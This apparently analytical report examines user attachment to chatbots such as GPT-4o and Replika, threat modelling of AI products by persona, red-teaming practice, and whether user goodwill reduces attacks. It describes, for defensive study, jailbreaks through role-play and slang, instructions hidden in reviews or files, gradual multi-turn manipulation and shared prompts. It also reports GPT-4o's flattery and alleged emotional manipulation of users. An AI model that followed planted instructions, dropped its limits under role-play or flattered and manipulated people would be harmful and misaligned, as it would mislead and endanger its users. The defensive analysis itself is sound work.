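Estimates of attachment also depend on who is posting and how researchers define attachment. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but the English posts also included more memes and in-jokes, which are harder to classify. Even for English posts from the same week, Naito's figure is well above Lai's 27%.

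### The users who did not post

People who use a campaign's hashtag mostly support the campaign, and they write for an audience that may reward strong feelings. People who didn't mind moving to GPT-5 had little reason to post. A few enthusiasts can also write a large share of the posts. The accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each.

Suppose 100,000 people use a model, 1% are heartbroken when it disappears, and half of those post about it under a hashtag. Almost everyone posting there will be one of those 500 heartbroken users. A researcher who read every post would learn a lot about why they were upset, but nothing about the 99,000 users who weren't.

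OpenAI's figure of 0.1% doesn't measure attachment either. People petitioning for the weights objected that ChatGPT had spent months switching users to GPT-5 automatically, and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. The figure therefore missed some attached users, and some of those it counted may have chosen the model out of habit. It could also represent a lot of people, since it amounts to 100,000 for every 100 million users. A survey of randomly chosen former users would measure attachment much better, but none of these studies included one.

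### Replika and Soulmate

Earlier cases involved apps whose stated purpose was companionship. In 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay from the app. In a case study summarised by Lai, Ciriello and colleagues found that users experienced this as the death of their companion and felt betrayed by the company. A Harvard Business School study, cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), found that users were more satisfied with their relationship with Replika than with their close friendships, and that about 37% called it a partner.

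Soulmate, another companion app, shut down completely. In research that Lai also summarises, Banks found that users described the end as a deletion, a departure or a death. Users who thought their companion's personality could move to another service might try to "reincarnate" it there, while those who thought it was bound to the app mourned it as lost for good.

| Case | What the operator did | What users could still do |
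|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | Changed the character's behaviour | Stay, protest or leave |
| Soulmate | Closed the service | Recreate the character elsewhere |
| GPT-4o, 2025–26 | Removed one model from a service that continued | Protest, adapt to a newer model or use the API |

Recreating a companion on another service is usually what Hirschman called exit, which means leaving rather than complaining. It need not harm anyone, though the new service may have weaker safeguards.

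Few GPT-4o campaigners wrote about moving to alternatives, which were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret. Lai had also noticed this and inferred that people thought their companion could not exist outside OpenAI's service. A simpler explanation is that people who had decided to leave stopped posting under #keep4o.

### Loyalty to the persona and the operator's safety decisions

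Users who defend a chatbot's persona may be working against its operator, and sometimes against a measure meant to protect those users, whereas someone who stops a vandal from kicking a delivery robot is helping the robot's operator.

Routing is the clearest example. OpenAI switched models in sensitive conversations for safety reasons, and many campaigners wanted the switching to stop. Wu's category for this demand accounts for 21% of the posts that demanded anything, but it also covers ordinary changes to the model's settings, so we can't tell how many people opposed a safeguard. Some may have accepted the aim but objected to selecting one model and getting another without warning. When people gave reasons for this demand, they more often said that nothing matched GPT-4o, or complained about the style and quality of the replies, than raised their rights.

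Some evidence suggests that the newer models were safer in one important respect, recognising a crisis. Keeman and Keeman sent identical scripted messages to GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, and an automated judge gave 2,100 replies scores out of 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.41 for crisis recognition and GPT-5-mini averaged 9.20. The gap was far wider early in a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice better left to a professional, and it scored lower for safe advice (9.28 compared with 9.70).

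The models scored almost the same for empathy, but Keeman and Keeman go too far in concluding that users had mistaken a change in safety behaviour for lost empathy. The researchers had instructed every model to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in their usual manner, and scripted conversations lack the months of shared history that users missed. They also tested the smallest model of the GPT-5 family, not the one that replaced GPT-4o for most subscribers. The crisis scores are more useful because they show that a model people find comforting can still miss signs of danger.

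Other fans try to get around a limit instead of protesting it, for example by using a prompt that restores a companion's old affection. None of the studies of the GPT-4o campaign counted such prompts. People who moved to the API to keep talking to GPT-4o weren't attacking anything, since using it was allowed. Not every attempt to reshape a character comes from loyalty, as the "taming" of Lee Luda showed.

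Users may also press an operator to keep a model that the operator's own staff consider harmful. In November 2025 an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that it did not properly serve people's interests, and said he hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that he later apologised for the wording but stood by the argument. He thought training on human approval had made the model good at flattering people and reinforcing their delusions. He believed users loved it for this reason, so he saw their campaign to save it as evidence of the problem.

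GPT-4o did flatter users, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update after a few days because it made the model praise them excessively. Families later sued the company, and seven lawsuits filed in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. But a campaign to keep a model can't show whether it manipulates people or helps them, because people would defend it in either case, and fans also campaign to save cancelled television programmes. Roon's argument does support the narrower point that users' devotion is no evidence that a model is safe.

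In its January announcement of the retirement, OpenAI cited low use and better replacements. It did not publicly give danger as its reason, and it kept selling GPT-4o to developers. But it had earlier listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. The dispute was therefore partly about safety and partly about which products a company should keep running.

The demand for the weights raises a more serious conflict. If OpenAI published them, anyone could run GPT-4o without routing or other safeguards, and the company could never withdraw it. A coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group argued in July 2026 that releasing them would be acceptable because OpenAI had rated the model a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. Those ratings don't address emotional dependence, the harm at issue in the lawsuits. They also date from August 2024,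 and the coalition wants the March 2025 version.

Preserving a model without publishing it avoids this problem. 量子位 reports that Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it also kept the model available to paying users. Storage alone would satisfy people who fear deletion, but not those who want to keep talking to their companion.

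Naito argues that attachment makes later safety changes politically or commercially difficult, so companies should act before it becomes widespread. The GPT-4o campaign partly supports this. It delayed the model's removal from ChatGPT by about six months but did not prevent it, and OpenAI introduced routing during the delay despite the protests. A smaller company that depended on a few thousand devoted subscribers might have found it harder to refuse them.

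### The users' case

The campaigners had reasonable complaints even if OpenAI was right to retire the model. Many had paid for a service that let them choose between models, and in August 2025 OpenAI removed that choice overnight. One user told the company, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." According to a forum post, *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, customer support had confirmed in writing that June that no existing models would disappear when GPT-5 arrived. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but in 2026 OpenAI gave users fifteen days.

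The removal also disrupted work. People had spent months learning how to get good results from GPT-4o, and a more capable model could still be worse for a particular task. A user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Altman conceded that abruptly removing models people depended on for work "was a mistake", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

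The grief also deserves to be taken seriously, whether or not GPT-4o could feel anything, since people grieve for houses and routines too. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said the model had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Some autistic people used it to sort out their emotions and put them into words. Such accounts can't establish that GPT-4o improved anyone's health, but they show that the people who lost it could include some who had little other support.

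Most of these complaints are about how OpenAI removed the model, and a company can address them without reversing a safety decision. Naito recommends gradual changes and a short period in which both models are available. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. If a model is putting people in danger, even a short overlap prolongs the risk, so the operator would need to add safeguards in the meantime and tell users about them.

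### Whether attached users hold back or report faults

The studies of GPT-4o, Replika and Soulmate don't show whether people who love a chatbot insult it less and help its operator more, because they examined reactions to a loss and did not count insults or fault reports before it. Evidence from other chatbots is mixed. Some of Zo's friends volunteered corrections, but its most engaged users also included manipulators who wanted to dominate it.

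Attached users may show restraint only towards the persona they favour. Some GPT-4o campaigners were openly hostile to GPT-5, and one dismissed its greater intelligence by remarking, "A lot of smart people are assholes." When an operator replaces a popular character, its most loyal users could therefore criticise the new one most harshly.

Attached users could be good at noticing faults because they know a chatbot's habits well. In September 2025, they spotted the routing from changes in the chatbot's replies. Wu argues that this knowledge is hard to get from standard tests and that companies should collect it before making major changes. But users are less likely to report a fault they enjoy, such as constant praise. They may also keep quiet about a dangerous reply if they fear the operator will change the character in response.

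To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to chat for three weeks with either a warm, stable character or a plain assistant running on the same model, much as Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to Replika or word games. They could then introduce one irritating fault, such as forgetting the user's name, and one pleasant fault, such as agreeing with everything the user says. Finally, they could make both chatbots more reserved. Counting insults, fault reports and attempts to undo the final change would show whether attachment makes people more helpful to the operator or only more protective of the character.

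## Putting purpose and persona into a threat model

A product's most devoted users sometimes oppose its safeguards or try to get around them, though few security teams would list these users as attackers. An operator is more likely to foresee such behavior if it considers whom the product's purpose and persona will attract.

The usual place to account for a system's purpose and persona is a *threat model*, which describes who might attack the system, what they want, what they can do and what harm follows. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a foundation that publishes advice on software security, builds one from four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job.

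Suppose a company releases the same language model as four products: a companion that remembers what users tell it about their lives, a shop agent that can give discounts and issue refunds, a school tutor that gives pupils hints but not answers, and a general assistant that can read files and connect to a user's email.

### Building the model

For the shop agent, the team would start by listing the *assets*, or things worth protecting, such as the stock, the shop's money, its customers' addresses and its reputation. Then it would list possible *attackers* and their *motives*. A shopper may want a discount, a thief may want the addresses, and a prankster may want a rude reply to post online. Attackers also differ in their *abilities* and *access*. The shopper has patience and a chat window, while the thief may have technical skill and a stolen password. Finally, the team would estimate the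 *harm* each attack could do, so it can deal with the most likely and most serious ones first.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes four kinds of access. An attacker may be able to send the system messages, change documents or web pages that it reads, tamper with its training data, or alter the model itself. Every customer of the four products can send messages. If the shop agent reads product reviews, a stranger can change what it reads by writing one.

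Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers' goals, but they use "goal" to mean the property of the system that an attack violates. An attack can make a system unavailable, make it work wrongly, expose private information or get round restrictions on its use. A 13-year-old who makes the tutor swear to impress a friend therefore has the same goal as a rival company that does it to cause a scandal. This makes sense for organising defences, because the same technique often works for many purposes. But the tutor's operator can't use it to estimate how many attackers of each kind to expect, or whether they will get bored.

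In November, NIST (2026) released a draft new edition, which focuses on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December. It still classifies attackers by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

OWASP pays more attention to how people will use a product. It notes that every application has its own users and threats, and advises teams to consider the social, political and cultural setting as well as technical weaknesses. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* tells testers to learn how an organisation will use a system before they identify threats. The four questions don't mention persona, but a team could easily consider it under "what can go wrong".

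### Where positioning enters

An AI system's stated purpose and persona can change who uses it, what they want, how long they persist and whether they share what they find. The first two are the easiest to predict. For example, a companion attracts some people who want to dominate a character, and a shop agent attracts people who want a bargain.

Persistence matters because language models don't always give the same answer, so a trick that usually fails may work eventually. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. Someone who gives up after five attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding. Someone who makes 140 attempts, roughly the number of messages one journalist sent to Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, has a 76% chance. A persona that people enjoy struggling with could therefore be riskier than one that attracts more attackers but bores them into giving up early.

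Once someone posts a successful prompt on a forum, others can paste it instead of persisting until they find their own. A companion bot is more likely than a shop's refund bot to have a fan community, such as Luda's forum.

Vassilev and colleagues explain that language models receive instructions and other data through the same channel, which lets an attacker hide instructions in otherwise ordinary text. All four products have this weakness, and a kinder character would not remove it. Because the products share a model, someone who finds a way round the companion's limits may also have found a way round the tutor's. The company should therefore consider whether a provocative companion could attract skilled testers whose discoveries put schoolchildren at risk.

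A persona might even create a weakness. Vassilev and colleagues list role-play as a jailbreak method, along with telling a model to write in an unprofessional style, which can make its usual formal refusals less likely. Role-play is part of a companion's job, so its operator can't treat every request for it as suspicious. A character that always speaks in slang might also refuse less reliably than the same model without the persona. The operator can check this by sending the same forbidden requests with and without the persona's instructions.

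### One model, four products

In this table, E marks an entry that rests on evidence about similar systems or users, and J marks a judgment.

| Product | Likely attackers | Their targets | First abuses to test for | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Users who want to dominate or sexualise the character (E); devoted users who oppose new limits (E) | The character (E); the operator's safety limits (E) | Gradual attempts to make the character submissive (E); attempts to extract private information (E) | It encourages a user in crisis to self-harm (J) |
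| Shop agent | Bargain hunters (E); thieves (J) | Prices and stock (E); customer records (J) | Repeated requests for discounts (E); false claims of authority (J) | A thief obtains thousands of customers' details (J) |
| School tutor | Bored pupils (J); pupils who want finished homework (J) | The rule against giving answers (J); classmates (J) | A pupil posing as a teacher (J); requests for insults about a classmate (J) | It gives a child sexual material or advice on self-harm (J) |
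| General assistant | Curious users who push past a refusal (E); criminals who want help (E) | The limits on output (E); people outside the conversation (E) | Reworded requests after a refusal (E); hidden instructions in uploaded files (J) | It helps someone to kill people (J) |

There is more evidence about the companion than about the other systems, mainly from Zo and Luda. Choi and colleagues conclude from Luda's chats that developers should match both their test data and the strictness of their safeguards to a system's purpose. The company could reasonably let its companion flirt with adults but forbid the tutor to flirt with anyone.

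The evidence for the shop agent is weaker than the E's suggest, because it comes mainly from people who knew that Anthropic's AI shopkeeper was an experiment. The company should use this evidence to choose tests, not to forecast losses.

Every entry for the tutor is a judgment. The closest evidence comes from Osaka, where children attacked a robot, especially when they were in groups with no adult in charge. By analogy, a tutor on a classroom screen might face more mischief than one a pupil uses alone at home, though a teacher's presence could prevent it. Pupils who want the tutor to do their homework aren't hostile and may be polite. The company could replace some of these guesses with evidence by trying the tutor in a few classrooms before a wider release.

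For the general assistant, the UK survey by Grosse and Ebert provides evidence about curious users and about a less obvious danger, documents from strangers. Among people who used a chatbot at work, 39% had given it material they hadn't created themselves, and 24% had let it use other programs, such as their calendar or email. About 12% had done both, which could give a stranger access to the user's email through a document. These figures measure exposure in 2024, not attacks, and Grosse and Ebert cite research suggesting that exploits were rare.

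Criminals also use general assistants to attack other people. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on poorly protected devices. In such cases, the assistant may work as its maker intended, and the victims may never have used it.

### Attackers who respond to social cues

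The company also has to judge which of these attackers the system's persona could influence. *Bored users* want entertainment and may leave if they don't get it, as the would-be trolls did when Reddit's moderation bot never replied angrily. *Venting users* are reacting to how the system has treated them, so they may calm down if it fixes its mistake or at least doesn't sound smug. *Casual testers* often stop once they have satisfied their curiosity, and may hold back if a trick seems unfair.

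These people don't all respond the same way. A joke that amuses a bored user could infuriate someone still waiting for a correct answer. The evidence that a sympathetic persona restrains people is also mixed, so "responsive" means only that positioning has a reasonable chance of affecting them.

*Paid criminals* are much less likely to care about an agent's persona. Someone who wants customers' addresses will not give up because the shop's agent is called Daisy and loves gardening. But the agent's stated purpose may still matter to them, because it suggests what they could steal. A thief has more reason to attack a system that handles refunds than one that recommends films.

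*Committed campaigners*, such as Zo's alt-right trolls, can care about a system's persona and still be impossible to win over with charm. Devoted users who oppose a safety limit already love the character, so an operator is more likely to influence them by giving notice and explaining its decision than by making the character more lovable.

Automated programs can attack a system regardless of its persona. GAO reports that criminals have begun to use AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports a US government warning that such tools let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but don't change which vulnerabilities they target. Repairing those vulnerabilities therefore still helps. A person may have chosen the target partly for its purpose or reputation, but a pleasant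 persona doesn't protect the system once the program is running.

People who plant instructions in material that a system reads may never talk to it, and they might not know whether a companion or a shop agent will read their text. The operator can reduce the danger by limiting what a product can do after it reads something from a stranger. For example, the general assistant could ask the user before it sends an email.

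A person can move from one group to another. A bored pupil who finds a reliable way to get answers from the tutor and starts selling it to classmates now has a financial reason to continue, which making the tutor friendlier won't remove. The company should therefore keep reviewing how people behave.

### What expert testers can miss

Companies often check a threat model by *red teaming*, in which people simulate attacks to find weaknesses. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. They found that interviewees tended to overlook where people would use a system, how a conversation would develop and who might be harmed.

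Nineteen of the 22 tested only single turns, meaning one message and the model's reply. Such tests can't reproduce the way users gradually manipulated Zo over many sessions, or the growing hostility when a chatbot keeps making mistakes. They can also miss technical failures. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn conversation in English.

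Twenty interviewees treated red teaming as a search through all possible prompts for ones that make a model fail. This approach rewards testers for covering many prompts and succeeding often. It suits a general search for weaknesses but is of little use for assessing a particular product. If the company ran a standard set of prompts on its underlying model, it would get one score for all four products. It would not learn from that score that the companion is easy to manipulate over a month, or that the shop agent gives in to anyone who says they have had a bad day.

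Testers who reuse a collection also tend to adopt its definition of harm. One interviewee had used mostly questions about illegal activities, which seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. That may suit a general assistant, but a tutor's operator might worry more about a convincing false rumour about a pupil. None of the interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, so no teacher or shop manager could point this out.

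One interviewee, however, began by asking what an application was for, such as whether it served an insurance company's customers. Another became interested in red teaming after seeing anonymous users discuss how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and collected their discussions. A tester working through a standard list of crimes might never have thought of trying to tame a chatbot.

Applying these findings to experts whom a company hires is a judgment call, because fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, where testers may know the product and its customers much better. Even so, hired experts differ from ordinary users in ways that training can't easily remove. They have permission to attack, are paid to continue and usually have a deadline. They are unlikely to fall in love with the companion or to spend a lunch break with friends trying to make the tutor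 say something rude.

Ordinary users can't replace experts, who are still better able to find weaknesses that require technical knowledge. OWASP recommends consulting both, along with people who know the subject and members of the groups a product is for. The company could ask teachers what pupils do with other classroom software and let a small group of adults use the companion for several weeks. It should also test the shop agent with a crowd like the one that defeated Anthropic's shopkeeper.

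Inviting people to attack a product can't show how many would attack it unprompted. A limited release to real customers, who know that the company is studying their conversations, would be more realistic. Some customers would behave better because they knew they were being studied, so the company should treat the number of attacks it sees as a minimum.

### When to review it

The company should review the threat model whenever it changes a product's marketing, persona or audience, even if the model and software stay the same. Different changes affect different entries:

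| Change | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| An advertisement calls the shop agent "impossible to fool" | Whether it will attract testers who want to prove otherwise |
| The companion gets a younger, more flirtatious persona | Sexual harassment, and whether the character still refuses reliably |
| The tutor opens to younger children | Which replies could cause harm, and who can report them |
| The general assistant becomes available on a public social network | Pranks for an audience, and how fast methods will spread |

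In many companies, the people who write advertisements don't work with the people who test security. The simplest remedy is for the marketing team to tell the security team about a new slogan or character early enough to repeat the relevant tests before launch. Under the EU's AI Act, a new slogan may also change which uses of a system count as foreseeable misuse.

A product's audience can also change without any decision by the company, as when many users made GPT-4o a companion. The company behind the four products should regularly check what people use each one for. If lonely pupils begin to confide in the tutor at night, the company should run some of the companion's tests on it, even if it still markets the product as a tutor.

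Regular reviews are sensible even when nobody has noticed a change. In June, NIST (2026) reported a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Reviews that look for new technical attacks could also record who is attacking each product and what they seem to want.

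## Can user goodwill serve as a safety layer?

Most users never attack a product, so a company might hope that a likeable persona will make up for weaknesses in the product's other defences. *User goodwill* is people's willingness to not attack a system and to help it or its operator. A *safety layer* is a safeguard that an operator expects to reduce harm when other safeguards fail. To serve as one, goodwill would have to reduce harm by a roughly known amount, keep working when someone tries to defeat it, and not fail at the same time as the other safeguards.

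Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, opened to American adults in August 2022, had a more conventional safety layer. A separate program checked each reply and replaced it with a canned one if it seemed unsafe. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, tested this program on real conversations. It scored 51 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed unsafe messages with false alarms, and 98 after they retrained it on such conversations. The comparison favors the new version, because the test included failures that the old one had let through. Still, Meta could measure how well the program worked and check whether a change improved it.

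Nobody has measured what share of attackers user goodwill would stop. The experiments on personas mostly measured opinions or willingness to cooperate, so an operator can't tell whether a friendlier character would stop 5% of attackers or 50%. The share of users who attack in the first place is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues report that about 30% of BlenderBot 3's users were adversarial or toxic, but they counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety program flagged more than 5% of its messages, so a single flag was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages.

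Goodwill is also weakest when an AI system is under the most pressure. Paid criminals have little reason to care about a persona, and people in economic games took an AI's money with little guilt and didn't need to dislike it to do so. Ordinary users lose patience when a chatbot keeps making mistakes. A faulty update could therefore make a chatbot easier to attack and lose the operator its users' goodwill at the same time.

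BlenderBot 3's conversations suggest goodwill and other safeguards tend to fail together. Paid raters judged 0.6% of the bot's messages inappropriate in ordinary conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. At those rates, adversarial conversations contained 29% of the bot's messages but about 62% of its inappropriate ones. Xu and colleagues think users either goaded the bot or set it a bad example.

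An operator's estimate of overall risk depends on whether training and user goodwill tend to fail in the same conversations. Suppose a model's training fails in 1% of conversations and users' goodwill fails in 10%. If the failures are unrelated, both happen in 0.1% of conversations. If training fails only with hostile users, both happen in 1%, ten times as often.

### If a persona halved the number of attackers

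Suppose a product has a million users, 10,000 of whom would attack it, and a new persona creates so much goodwill that only 5,000 would. Each attacker has a 0.001 chance of success, independently of the others.

The expected number of successes is the number of attackers, *n*, multiplied by each one's chance of success, *p*. The chance that all of them fail is (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*.

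| | Old persona | New persona |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected successes | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one success | 99.995% | 99.3% |

If each successful attack costs a shop a $50 refund, the new persona cuts the expected loss from $500 to $250. Halving the number of attackers is worthwhile when harm adds up case by case. But if a single success lets a thief copy the whole customer database, the shop is almost as likely to lose it as before. To bring the chance of that below 50%, the persona would have to deter more than 93% of the attackers.

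If the attacks were spread evenly over a year, the persona would still delay the first successful one from about five weeks to about ten on average. That helps an operator that uses the extra weeks to find and fix the weakness.

A technical safeguard that halved each attacker's chance of success would do no better than user goodwill that halved the number of attackers, but technical safeguards can often do much more. Xu and colleagues trained a small version of BlenderBot to change the subject when a conversation became unsafe. In the most adversarial test conversations, its share of safe replies rose from 64.2% to 99.6%, so unsafe replies became about 90 times rarer.

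Suppose a similar improvement made each attack in the invented example 100 times less likely to succeed. The chance of at least one success among 10,000 attackers would fall to 9.5%. If goodwill then halved the number of attackers, the chance would fall to 4.9%. When one successful attack is enough to cause the harm, goodwill therefore helps most if the other defences are already strong.

The example overstates how much the persona helps because it assumes that all attackers are equally skilled. A persona is more likely to put off casual attackers than skilled ones. Suppose 9,000 casual attackers account for 0.9 of the 10 expected successes and 1,000 skilled attackers account for the other 9.1. If the persona puts off 5,000 casual attackers and no skilled ones, expected successes fall only from 10 to 9.5.

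Attackers also share methods, so their results aren't independent. If the first of the 5,000 to succeed posts a prompt that works for everyone, the expected number of successes rises from 5 to almost 5,000. Sharing can also make attacks less effective than the formula predicts. If everyone pastes the same prompt and the operator has already blocked it, 10,000 attackers are no more dangerous than one. An operator should therefore count different methods as well as attackers.

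### What helpful users contribute

Goodwill helps operators monitor a product more than it blocks attackers. Suppose an operator's staff can read 5,000 suspicious conversations a month, and each attacker produces one. With 10,000 attackers, half the conversations go unread. If goodwill reduces the number of attackers to 5,000, the staff can read every conversation and may notice a dangerous new method sooner.

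Large operators have far more cases than this. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. A 1% reduction would have meant 114,000 fewer bans. But the total doesn't measure hostility alone, because Anthropic can also ban people for using Claude from an unsupported region, and a nicer persona wouldn't prevent those bans.

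Users can also report faults and rate replies. About 31% of BlenderBot 3's users gave at least one thumbs up or thumbs down, although they rated only about 4.5% of the bot's messages. Paid raters judged 90% of the messages users liked to be good, compared with 82.5% of the messages users hadn't rated. Complaints were less reliable, as the raters saw nothing wrong with 46% of the messages users had marked as inappropriate.

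Xu and colleagues used these ratings to train a program to recognise good replies. The program was right 80.7% of the time when trained on about 94,000 ratings from users, and 88.8% of the time when trained on about 23,000 from paid raters. Combining the two, after filtering out unreliable users, raised this to 89.2%. Free feedback was therefore useful, but it added little to careful paid ratings. It could matter more to a small operator that can't afford them.

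The conversations may have been more valuable than the ratings. Meta used them to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x, and 94.4% of its replies were good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Hostile users' messages helped by showing where the bot failed, and much of their feedback seemed genuine. Users can help improve a product without wishing it well, provided the operator can recognise when they are trying to mislead it.

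### Telling helpers from trolls

Meta's researchers also studied how to recognise misleading feedback. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used labels from simulated users to train a program to detect unsafe messages. When all the users were honest "helpers", the program misclassified 4% of test messages. When half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%.

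To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained the program on part of the data, had it predict the labels in the rest, and looked for labels that differed from the predictions. They could then remove individual labels, or remove everything from users whose labels differed too often. The most effective method against ordinary trolls was to remove the worst users first and then the remaining suspicious labels.

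| Method | Errors with ordinary trolls | Errors with "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Remove troll data with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

Removing users worked less well on its own because even trolls gave some correct labels. Judging each user's whole record as well as each label worked better because trolls tend to offend repeatedly. Ju and colleagues found a similar advantage when they looked for troll-like messages in 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations.

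All the filters failed against "gaslight" trolls, who sent only subtly unsafe messages and labelled every one safe. Errors were more common with filtering than without it. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages for the program to learn from.

Sincere users could cause a similar problem. If most of a companion's users approve of constant flattery, a filter that learns from their ratings might treat the few who object as trolls. Goodwill towards a character therefore doesn't guarantee good feedback, and an operator should have people who aren't fans check some replies.

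### Whether a reply can restore restraint

If a user has already become abusive, the chatbot's reply might restore some restraint. Cercas Curry and Rieser found that crowdworkers modestly preferred polite refusals, which averaged 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 for insults in return. People aged 45 and over particularly disliked jokes in reply to harassment, and raters thought that avoiding a direct answer was most suitable after a sexual demand.

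These people were judging what would be acceptable at work, not what would stop an abuser. Chin and colleagues came closer to studying what would stop abuse by having participants abuse three conversational agents. Participants felt less angry and more guilty when an agent replied with empathy than when it avoided the subject or attacked them in return. Guilt might discourage further abuse. But Cercas Curry and Rieser point out that participants in an early version of this research were following instructions, so they may have reacted differently from people who abuse a chatbot by choice.

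*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) later tested replies to offensive remarks on real users, who chatted with a bot through Amazon's Alexa between May and August 2020. When someone said something offensive, the bot randomly chose a type of reply and used it for the rest of the conversation. The researchers recorded whether the person offended again in that conversation.

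| Type of reply | Offended again | Average turns until the next offence |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to discuss it | 92% | 1.0 |
| Ask why the person said it | 95% | 1.1 |
| Decline, then raise a new topic | 47% | 7.3 |
| Point out that it was inappropriate, then raise a new topic | 47% | 6.8 |
| Sympathise, then raise a new topic | 43% | 6.7 |
| Decline using the person's name, then raise a new topic | 41% | 8.6 |

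Changing the subject, for example by asking about the person's favourite musician, roughly halved repeat offences. This is strong evidence because the people hadn't been told to be abusive and the bot chose its replies at random. People who got a new topic also tended to talk for longer, which gave them more opportunities to offend again, yet fewer did.

Tone mattered much less. Sympathy reduced repeat offences by only 3.5 percentage points compared with declining and changing the subject, which may be due to chance. Using the person's name may have helped slightly, but the bot could do this only with people who had volunteered one.

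The new topic may have distracted people without making them more considerate. Li and colleagues measured only whether people offended again in the same conversation, not whether they did so the next day. Even after the most successful reply, four in ten people offended again. The experiment also dealt with offensive language, so it doesn't show that changing the subject would stop someone who wants a refund or a forbidden answer.

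Li and colleagues worry that just changing the subject after an offensive remark could suggest that women will tolerate such treatment, since Alexa has a female voice by default and more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual. But in their results, people offended again at almost the same rate whether the bot only changed the subject or first told them that the remark was inappropriate, so an operator can have the bot object to abuse and still change the subject.

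### Timeouts and ended conversations

Some systems stop replying instead. Zo had filters that deflected problematic messages, and a user who triggered them repeatedly got a *timeout*, during which Zo did not respond. Brinkman and Grudin found that this usually made raging users angrier.

That is a reason not to expect timeouts to restore goodwill, but it is weak evidence about users in general. The users who raged were only some of a small group of abusers, and nobody compared them with similar users who didn't get timeouts. Even when a timeout doesn't calm anyone, it can still work as a safeguard, because a chatbot can't produce anything harmful while it isn't replying.

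In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations, but only in "rare, extreme" cases (Jackson, 2025, *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*). The user can immediately start a new conversation, or edit an earlier message and continue from there (Tech.co, *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions*). Anthropic told Claude not to end a conversation if users might harm themselves or someone else.

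This would barely slow a determined attacker, who could edit the message and try again. But Anthropic introduced it mainly as a precaution in case its models have welfare that matters. ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* reports that the company was "highly uncertain" about Claude's moral status and did not claim that conversations could harm it.

In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic banned sustained, needless cruelty towards its models, effective 12 November. The ban applies only to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. It exempts dark fiction and model testing. Sood (2026) writes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that Anthropic enforces the ban mainly by ending conversations,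 and that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users for such abuse.

The exemptions make the rule fairer to users, but they also show why it isn't much of a safety layer. The attackers who worry a security team usually have a purpose, such as stealing data or embarrassing the company. Other rules cover many of them, while this one targets people whose cruelty seems to have no purpose. The rule could still encourage better manners by making clear what the company considers unacceptable, but it has been in force for less than a month, which is too short to tell.

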